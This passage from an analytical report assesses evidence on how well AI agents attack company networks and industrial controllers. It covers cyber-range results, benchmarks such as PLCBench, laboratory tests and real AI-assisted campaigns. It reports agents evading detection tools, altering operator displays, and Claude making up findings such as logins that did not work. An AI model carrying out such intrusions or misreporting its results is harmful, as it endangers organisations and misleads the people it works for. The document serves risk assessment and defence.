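The intervals, calculated here from the numbers of attempts, are very wide. Each covers the true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts, which gives an interval from 7% to 65%. If its true rate were 7%, it would finish three or more of ten attempts only about 2.5% of the time. If its true rate were 65%, it would finish three or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. An attacker would need about 15 attempts on average for each success at the low end of the interval, and fewer than two at the high end.

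The apparent doubling between April and May is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would get at least six of those nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one could not, but ten attempts per version are too few to show how large it was.

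### How reliable does each step have to be?

Completing a 32-step attack 30% of the time requires a high success rate at each step. Suppose that all the steps are equally hard, that success at one doesn't affect success at the next, and that a single failure ends the attempt. The model would then need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time (0.3^(1/32)). Raising that to about 98% would double the number of takeovers, to 60% of attempts.

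The assumptions are wrong, though, and AISI's averages are some evidence of this. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the seven that failed must have averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same 4% risk of failure, the failed attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average. Seven attempts are too few to prove much, but the model seems to have completed the early steps fairly easily and then reached harder ones.

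There are also more general reasons to doubt independence. An agent can retry a step while it has tokens left. A password or network map it finds early may help with several later steps. And a model that lacks a particular skill will tend to get stuck in the same place on every attempt.

Suppose instead that 31 of the steps are almost certain to succeed and one has a 30% chance. The overall success rate is still 30%, but a new model that is slightly better at that one step could suddenly start completing the whole range. A defender could also stop most attacks by making that step much harder, provided there was no way around it.

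AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones, and that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they wouldn't distinguish between the best models. It then began building harder ranges.

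### Zero Energy

The hardest simulated network so far is Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped to review its security design.

The network has separate corporate, management and research divisions, each with its own system for managing accounts and permissions. Its protections include a dedicated machine for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted traffic between machines, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity). The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details. To succeed, it must gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines.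 It proves this by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

The biggest difference from The Last Ones is that nobody planted a route to the goal. The NCSC's review found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relaying another outlet's account. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

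AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none.

| Model | Completed runs solved | 95% confidence interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72 to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
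| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | not calculated | none | none |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 runs on this range, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. If that rate were p, the probability of solving all 12 would be p^12, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.74, the lower end of the interval. Mathur reported that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so it is reasonable to leave that run out.

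Luck is a very poor explanation for the gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, randomly assigning the 12 successes and three failures to the 15 attempts would give Sol all three failures only once in 455 times.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most headlines about the test gave this time, rounded to five hours, but the model's median run took almost three times as long. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is more informative than either figure, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than two-fifths of the time and money even though the two models came out only about ten weeks apart.

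The models also worked in ways that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned on different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters because the designers would presumably have guarded against methods that a model can recall from published material among the first things they did.

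### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

AISI listed many caveats to the result. Most, but not all, describe ways in which the range was easier to attack than a well-run company network.

| Test condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The result measures ability; users of the public version would face refusals and monitoring |
| No security team, human or AI, responded to incidents | Nobody investigated alerts or cut off the agent's access |
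| Some Windows protections were off, including one that guards login secrets | Stealing other users' logins was probably easier |
| The software had no patches from September 2026 or later | Any flaws that later patches fixed were still open |
| The goal was narrow | The agent didn't have to steal data, disrupt anything or keep its access |
| A router had the wrong settings | The agent could reach protected internal machines from the start |
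| The network was small and had no cloud services | The agent had less to search, and most real companies rely on cloud services |
| There were no real users and no clutter of old systems | The agent had no careless staff or forgotten machines to take advantage of |
| The internet was off | The agent couldn't look anything up or download tools |

The router mistake is probably the most damaging to the original aim of the test. AISI had intended the agent to start outside the network and take over some outward-facing machines first, but the agent could reach the internal services directly, including the servers that manage accounts. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", in which an attacker is already inside but has no login details. Zero Energy therefore tested much the same part of an attack as The Last Ones, though against much stronger protections, and did not show that the models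 could have got in from outside.

The mistake also complicates the claim that the range had no planted route. The test's builders left an opening without noticing, and the models found and used it. This is less impressive than defeating a correctly configured network, but it is still relevant because real networks contain similar mistakes, and their owners may be no quicker to notice them.

The result is still informative despite the faulty router, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It probably faced the same router, and if so, the mistake alone didn't make the range easy. The next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation between its parts, and AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others inside. That should show how much of the Astra models' success depended on the head start.

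The Windows protections were off because they did not work well with the virtual machines that the range runs on. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a part of the computer that ordinary programs can't read. Intruders often use stolen logins to move from machine to machine, so turning it off could have made a substantial difference, but measuring that difference would require running the test again.

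The old patches are less of a concern. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the network was at least ten weeks behind on patches. Many organisations take 30 to 60 days to patch critical flaws, so the network was only somewhat out of date. A network patched within hours, as the NCSC now advises for systems exposed to the internet, would be harder to attack.

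The simulated network has no cloud services, and AISI points out that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. Such networks are probably more common among organisations that deliberately keep sensitive research away from outside providers, the organisations most relevant to this topic.

### A floor for the models, but no proof about real organisations

AISI and the NCSC drew seemingly contradictory conclusions from the same result. AISI wrote that the models' abilities probably exceeded what it had reported and that the findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the results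 as proof that AI can now break into any well-protected organisation at will. He added that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Both statements can be true. AISI was describing the models, which might do better with, for example, a larger budget, while Haigh was describing the organisations they might attack, which have security teams and other defences that the range lacked. A model could be more capable than the test showed and still fail against a company that detected it early.

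The result is a floor on the models' ability only for the range as it actually ran, with a misconfigured router and some protections missing. The models might also solve the range that AISI meant to build every time, but these 23 successful runs don't establish that.

The confidence intervals have the same limit, because all 12 runs were on one network. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in every run is good evidence that it would solve Zero Energy again, but the sample size for claims about company networks in general is one. Another network with equally strong protections might contain no mistake that the model could exploit.

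In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh wrote that progress in the best models changes the risk for all organisations, and told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks, since it had a recent design and none of the neglected equipment that large organisations accumulate.

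The caveat about safeguards may not apply for long either. An attacker must currently get past OpenAI's refusals and monitoring to use Astra, or obtain the unrestricted version. But Haigh expected open-weight models with comparable abilities to appear during 2027, and anyone who downloads one can run it without company monitoring and try to train away its refusals.

### Ranges built by other researchers

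AISI keeps its ranges private and tests each model on very few of them. Other groups have built ranges with different strengths, and their results are less dramatic.

Liu and colleagues' AgentCyberRange benchmark, whose web application tests were covered in the previous section, also has eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines. The agent begins at an entry point and tries to spread through the network. Liu and colleagues report that the best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, completed 31.7% of these tasks, and 46.3% when given more concrete hints. The hints can include the network's layout and specific known flaws, so even an agent that knew a good deal about its target failed more than half of the tasks.

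The 31.7% is close to GPT-5.5's three takeovers in ten attempts on The Last Ones, but it measures something different. The total benchmark size given by Liu and colleagues suggests that each of the 156 machines counts as one task. If so, the agent captured about 49 of them. It was still far from taking over all eight networks.

The defences are the more valuable part of this benchmark. Some networks have antivirus software, monitoring that reacts to suspicious behaviour, or honeypots, which are decoy machines that legitimate users have no reason to touch. Agents sometimes altered their attack code to get past a machine's defences. They also accessed honeypots, left warning signs, and performed inconsistently between runs. Against an alert defender, these faults could matter more than the average score, because a single contact with a honeypot is enough to reveal an intruder.

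An earlier benchmark, *PACEbench* (2025), had pointed in the same direction. It tested seven models on single vulnerable machines, on vulnerable machines mixed in with secure ones, on chains of machines, and on machines behind defensive software. None of the models got past the defences. All seven are now well out of date, and Liu and colleagues' agents got past some defences only about a year later, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

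Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* bases its scenarios on real incidents. The company's researchers identify the decisions the attackers faced, turn these into a tree of possible paths, and build a new environment around it so that a model can't rely on having read about the original. The tests range from single tasks to one branch of the tree to a full campaign with several possible routes. The environments include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. They also include simulated employees, some more security-conscious than others, whom the model can try to deceive. Deceiving staff is a common way into real organisations, but neither of AISI's company ranges tests it.

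Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on CyScenarioBench and GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%. On Zero Energy, the same two models scored zero and 100%. The gap is probably wider on Zero Energy because of how the tests are scored. Zero Energy is a single challenge, so a small improvement can take a model that is just short of the required skill from never succeeding to always succeeding. CyScenarioBench averages results over scenarios of varying difficulty, so the same improvement raises the score more gradually. This makes it the better guide to how fast models are improving. GPT-6 Astra still fails at about four in ten of Irregular's scenarios.

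Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench's simulated staff and defences can't fully reproduce real ones, that its measures of how errors build up over a long attack are crude, and that it doesn't yet properly test groups of agents working together. Because the scenarios are private, outsiders can't check how strong the simulated defences are, so it is hard to translate the 59% into a chance of success against any particular organisation.

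### Real detection tools: AISI's test on its own systems

Researchers can make tests less artificial by having models attack a system that people actually use. AISI came close to this in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to attack a staging version of the institute's own research platform, a separate copy that engineers use to try out changes. The copy held no real data, but it had the same weaknesses and detection systems as the live platform. It also ran in the cloud, unlike Zero Energy.

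The simulated attacker started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach other people's data. AISI used the models in three ways: a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, an agent explored the running system by itself, and a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

The code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most findings that the models labelled high or critical. Many of those findings were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit, and sorting through them took so much of the senior engineers' time that this became the most labour-intensive method. The other two methods produced fewer but more conclusive results, presumably because an agent with access to a running system can quickly test whether an attack works.

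Both of those methods uncovered the same serious flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could have exploited it in five steps to reach other users' work and data, without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and AISI has since fixed the flaw.

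This is some of the best evidence that success on ranges carries over to real systems. Nobody planted the flaw, the system was in working order, and its owner has unusual expertise in AI-assisted attacks. But it is a single case, and the attacker began with legitimate access, so it resembles an attack by a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen employee login more than a break-in from outside. AISI's staff also knew the platform well enough to set the agent up sensibly and recognise which findings mattered.

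A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced monitoring system detected some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic.

Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. AISI's account covers what the tools flagged but doesn't describe a security team trying to stop the agent, so even this test doesn't show whether defenders would have succeeded. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, but that this helps only if the defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, and its fastest took just over five. A team that watches its alerts around the clock would have a reasonable chance to step in, while one that reads them the next morning might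 be too late.

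## Attacks on simulated and real industrial controllers

The Zero Energy test ended when a model gained administrative control of a group of Windows machines. In a plant, an attacker with that much control could still be several steps away from moving a valve, and further from causing a particular failure. *Closing the Applied Cybersecurity Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which proposes a way to assess water systems, separates three stages of an attack: breaking in, reaching the operational technology (OT), and affecting the physical process. Tests of AI models on OT differ mainly in which of these stages they cover.

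### Why an accepted command may change nothing

A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs its control loop using both stored settings and live sensor readings. Other computers on the network can often read and change some of its stored values. If an attacker changes one and the PLC confirms the change, a test designed for office networks would probably count the attack as a success.

But the physical process may carry on as before. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, give three reasons:

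- The value may have nothing to do with the process.
- The control program may overwrite it.
- The change may affect the process, but too weakly or too briefly to matter. In the earlier tank example, an attacker might increase the inflow, only for the controller to notice the rising level and correct it.

An attacker also has to work out what the stored values mean. The same pump command can be stored under a name on one manufacturer's PLC and in a numbered slot on another's.

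A test that counts only intended effects misses accidental harm. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt them.

### Planning an attack: the Frenos study

In October 2026, the security company Frenos published the results of 16,980 tests on ten AI models it did not name. Three of them produced successful attack plans in about 90% of attempts, though that figure covers only part of the study. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the tests consisted of 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

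Frenos told the models about the target, the access the attacker already had, the available actions and the objective. The models had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers checked in a simulator whether it would reach the objective. The models did not have to find out anything about the target for themselves, and nobody carried out an attack. Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the success rates:

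| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

No model scored between 36.2% and 89.5%. A model could have scored low because it planned badly or because it refused to help. Frenos withheld the models' names, so outsiders can't rerun the tests to find out which.

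Models with the same average success rate can also perform very differently. Frenos therefore distinguished coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, from consistency, the share of attempts that succeeded. A model with a 31.9% success rate might solve about a third of the paths on every attempt, or it might solve each path on about a third of its attempts. The second model would be more useful to an attacker who could check its plans and ask again.

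The models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they didn't have. An expert might catch such mistakes, but an agent acting on the plan would probably discover them only when a step failed. But Frenos's chief technology officer told Sabin that the setup was fairly simple and that a better scaffold might have raised the scores.

Frenos sells security products, so it benefits if people worry about attacks on OT. The test's design is a bigger reason for caution. The 90% result shows that some models can reason well about an industrial attack when somebody has already gathered the facts, but gathering them may be much of the work.

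### Reaching the controls: AISI's Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is an AISI range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. As in The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network and faces no defenders.

Mythos Preview could not complete the range in April 2026. AISI warned against concluding that the model was good at attacking offices but bad at attacking plants, because it had got stuck in the IT sections. The result therefore gave very little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

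In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65%. If the April version also had ten attempts and the two versions were equally good, there would be about an 11% chance that all three successes came from the newer one. The newer version also did better on The Last Ones, which is further evidence that it is more capable.

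AISI's May figures give the number of completed attempts but don't separate the IT steps from the industrial ones. The newer version may simply have got past the IT obstacle and then been able to complete the rest. Either way, the result showed that a model could follow a complete route through an undefended network to an industrial target.

### From access to a physical effect: PLCBench

PLCBench, from August 2026, covers the last stage in much more detail. Zhou and colleagues, at two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol, connected four real commercial PLCs, each from a different manufacturer, to computer simulations of physical processes. The PLCs ran real control programs and received simulated sensor readings, and the simulations responded to their commands, so the researchers could let an attack run to the end without damaging anything.

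The four processes were a single tank, a heater, a vessel with linked level and temperature, and a set of four linked tanks. Five models each attempted every combination of PLC and process three times, for 240 runs. In each run, the agent had up to an hour and 100 actions to push the process into a specified harmful state and keep it there for 30 seconds.

The agent started every run with network access to the PLC. It received the PLC's address, a description of the process, the goal and some live readings. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values mattered. The researchers scored the runs from independent records of the network and the process, so an agent's false claim of success would not count.

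| Stage reached | Runs out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value linked to the process | 137 |
| Held the process in a warning state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Sustained the full physical goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

Overall, 75 runs succeeded (31.3%). Most of the failed runs either stopped before a first valid read (98 runs) or changed a relevant value but did not sustain the effect (62 runs). Counting any accepted change as a success would have raised the number of successes to 141.

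The average also hides a wide gap between the models:

| Model | Sustained the goal | Combinations solved at least once | Combinations solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 of 48 (79%) | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 of 48 (31%) | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 of 48 (19%) | 4 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 of 48 (17%) | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 48 (10%) | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

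The 79% matters more to a plant owner than the 31.3%, because an attacker would presumably choose the best model available. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so the lower scores may partly reflect refusals rather than inability. The test predates the Astra models.

The 79% applies only to an attacker who can already reach the controller. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting that far (an invented number), the overall chance of a sustained effect would be about 8%.

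#### Unfamiliar equipment

Two of the four PLCs accounted for 96 of the 98 early failures. On one, every agent found the right service, but only 12 of 60 runs read any data from it. On the other, only 12 of 60 runs found the service at all.

This offers owners of unusual equipment only limited reassurance, because the obstacle depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 got valid data from these two PLCs in 16 of its 24 runs, while three of the other models never did in a combined 72 runs. The obstacle disappeared when Zhou and colleagues replaced the real PLCs with a software version that all the agents could communicate with in the same way, and all 60 of those runs changed a relevant value.

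The second obstacle, sustaining the goal, remained. Half of the software runs that changed a relevant value overcame it, compared with 55% of such runs on real PLCs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar equipment slows agents down but isn't a lasting barrier. The evidence supports this for the four products they tested, all of which had publicly available software for communicating with them. A specialised system without such software might resist attack for longer.

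#### The physical process and what the agent can see

Among runs that changed a relevant value, agents achieved the goal in 25 of 34 on the single tank but only 11 of 33 on the four linked tanks. The four-tank goal was to bring one tank to a high level while keeping another within a middle range, and changing one affected the others. Real plants can have far more than four linked variables, so causing a precise effect there would probably be harder. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the process would have an easier task.

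The researchers also repeated 90 of the runs with more detailed information about the state of the process. The share of runs that sustained the goal after a relevant change rose from 44.2% (38 of 86) to 64.0% (57 of 89). If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but the same models and PLCs appeared repeatedly, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. The extra information made almost no difference to results in the earlier stages.

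Live readings therefore help attackers as well as operators. Zhou and colleagues recommend that permission to see detailed data not automatically include permission to change anything. The result also fits the earlier point about air gaps, since an agent would probably find a process harder to control if it couldn't see what the process was doing. But the experiment only added to the information the agents already had, and did not test them without it.

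#### How far the results apply to a plant

Some features of PLCBench made success easier than it might be in a plant. The researchers had checked that every goal was achievable and set up the PLCs to accept changes, and no operators were watching. The harmful states lasted seconds in a simulation, and the study did not examine equipment damage or effects across a whole plant. In 40 of the 115 runs that reached a five-second warning state, the agent failed to sustain the goal for 30 seconds. Operators might be able to step in at that stage, though nobody measured how long they would have.

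The simulated processes had some protection that reacted when a measurement became extreme, but it did not prevent every harmful state short of those extremes or every harmful combination of measurements. Zhou and colleagues suggest that where the consequences are serious, safety mechanisms should be independent of the controller that an attacker might change, but they did not test this or any of their other suggested defences. Their results are therefore much better evidence about ordinary control systems than about a separate safety system such as the one that shuts down a reactor.

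### Tests with real machinery

In October 2026, the consulting and technology company Booz Allen published preliminary findings from tests in a setting closer to a working plant. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The models achieved all eight attack objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In the last test, a model found the arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

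The operators gave the models the network boundaries and some general directions, but no engineering documents. Both models came from leading developers that Booz Allen did not name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). A person had to approve every use of a vulnerability and every action with a physical effect, so the models were not working entirely on their own, and the approver may have filtered out some mistakes.

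Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reported that a model reached the industrial control network from a breach at the edge in just over 16 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. The two networks were different, so this doesn't show that plants are easier to attack than offices. But a security team that had time to respond on Zero Energy might have had almost none in Townsend's test.

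Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting kept a motor from starting remotely. The models often found workarounds, although Help Net Security notes that they mostly did things a skilled engineer could do. Their advantage was combining the work of several specialists and doing it faster.

In another test, a model changed what the control-room screens displayed. Operators depend on those screens to know when to intervene, so an attacker who altered both the process and the display, as Stuxnet's makers did, would make manual intervention less likely.

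Moving an arm is probably easier than causing the physical effects in PLCBench, because an arm is built to go where it is commanded, whereas a tank's controller keeps counteracting the change the attacker wants. Booz Allen sells a defence product against AI-powered attacks, so like Frenos it has a commercial interest in the subject. The published accounts list the objectives achieved but not the number of attempts, so it is hard to turn "all eight" into a success rate.

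An experiment by the security company Forescout, reported in September 2026, had less dramatic results. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to adapt a known exploit from one PLC model to another by the same manufacturer. The work took eight hours and 32 minutes and cost about $536, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. The agent followed many false leads, and the researchers had to redirect it to the relevant part of the code. Once the exploit worked, though, the agent wrote several more attack programs within minutes.

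The experiment had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much time the AI saved. The experts might have adapted the exploit without it. The researchers eventually used Opus 4.6, which was much worse at writing exploits than Mythos Preview in the tests on ordinary software. A newer model might need less help, although low-level industrial code could remain harder for it than browser code.

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that the experiment ended with the controller permanently disabled. This would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to control a process quietly, but it might be enough for one who only wanted to stop the process.

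### Can the results be combined?

The tests cover different parts of an attack, and "success" means something different in each.

| Test | What success meant | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Frenos | A plan that reached its objective in a simulator | Finding information about the target and carrying out the plan |
| Cooling Tower | A complete route through a network to an industrial target | Getting in from outside and facing defenders |
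| Forescout | The attacker's code running on one real controller | Reaching the controller and causing a chosen effect |
| PLCBench | A harmful state lasting 30 seconds in a simulated process | Reaching the controller, facing operators and damaging equipment |
| Booz Allen | Eight laboratory objectives, including moving a real arm | Acting without human approval and attacking a working plant |

The success rates from these tests can't be multiplied to give a sound estimate of how often a whole attack would succeed. Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower 30% of the time and GPT-5.5 sustained its goal in 79% of PLCBench runs, which would give 24%. However, the two figures come from different models on different systems, and Cooling Tower already includes an industrial part, so the calculation would count some of the same work twice. Defenders could also lower both rates at once, and an attacker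 who could retry might raise them.

A better estimate would require many runs by the same model, starting outside a defended network and ending with a sustained physical effect. Booz Allen's laboratory came closest, but it used human approval and published few details. Researchers are also extending tests to other industries. *CritBench* (2026), for example, tests how well agents explore a digital electricity substation, interpret its communications and change its state.

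The US Department of Energy has a tool called Stormbreaker for testing AI on defensive and offensive tasks in critical infrastructure. Users can change one component, such as the instructions or the model's tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. An operator could use the second method to find out how much protection is needed to stop a model that succeeds in a laboratory test without defenses.

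## Real attacks with AI, and test agents that reached real systems

Most of the tests so far used systems that researchers had built or chosen, and few included anyone trying to stop the model. Real attacks target working organisations, some of which have staff who notice an intruder and respond.

In other ways, incidents are weaker evidence than tests. They have no control group, so nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without AI. Victims and AI companies disclose only part of what they know. A failed attack may leave nothing worth reporting, and the most careful attackers may escape notice, so the public record could make AI-assisted attacks look either more or less successful than they are.

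### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its Claude Code agent, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. If a handful means four or five, the group got into about 15% of its targets. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstated the number of break-ins in its opening, which said the group had breached at least 30 organisations, roughly the number it had targeted.

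Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. It mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen logins and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

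The 80–90% figure describes how people and AI divided the work, not how much the AI improved the group's chances. It also appears to leave out the software framework around Claude, which people had to build beforehand. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this framework was the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. That estimate is more useful for judging uplift, although it is one company's guess.

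Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack for defenders to look for, and said that the techniques were all standard and detectable with existing tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, pointed out that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up, or how often people had to step in. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the technical traces privately with other companies and research laboratories.

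Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have logins that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But they were using 2025 models, and later models completed much longer attacks on AISI's ranges without anyone checking their work along the way.

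### How the method spread

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

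Few tests measure how well AI agents help attackers evade detection, but one real case involved this. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, including defence and intelligence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its tools, and to rework any that had been detected. This is evidence that agents help attackers evade security software in real operations, but not that they help them evade a human security team. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reworked tools went unnoticed.

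None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's more capable Mythos-class models, so the tests cover more capable models than the recorded attacks do. The attacks therefore provide little evidence of what would happen if attackers had unrestricted use of a model like Mythos or Astra.

### The attempt on a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. In January, the attacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 files from the operation.

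Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker had not set out to attack operational technology and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. On its own, Claude identified one server as a link to industrial equipment and classified it as a valuable target. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the utility's operational controls.

The attacker therefore completed the first stage of an attack on a plant, breaking in, but failed at the second, reaching the OT. As a result, nobody learned whether the model could have affected the pumps. The case fills part of a gap in the Frenos study, which gave models all the facts about their target. In this attack, the model worked out for itself which machine mattered, and the attacker might otherwise have overlooked it.

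Dragos warns against hype. It had not seen AI autonomously disrupt infrastructure in real attacks, and it found that the models provided no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos sells protection for such systems and could gain from alarm, so its caution is fairly credible. But its evidence comes from models in use by early 2026, before the PLCBench and Booz Allen tests.

### Attacks on governments in late 2026

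The European Commission, the Canadian government and the British government reported attacks in October and November 2026 that they linked to AI. Some gave more support for that link than others.

The European Commission was the most definite about AI's role. Its spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool (Help Net Security, 2026, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*). The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. Its personnel systems, including payroll, were reportedly disrupted for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

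Canada's foreign minister was more tentative, saying that a cyberattack on the government "appears" to come from attackers using AI-enabled tools, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The intruders breached a system that issues export permits for controlled goods such as firearms. The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*.

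In Britain, the attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. Online services were taken offline as a precaution, but payments continued. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that it was "an AI-enabled attack". His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Burnham didn't say whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

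Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because attackers used fast automated tools long before they had language models. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the British assessment is not a completed forensic finding. None of the three governments named the attackers. It is reasonable to believe that AI played some part in these attacks, especially the one on the Commission, but the public evidence does not yet show how large that part was.

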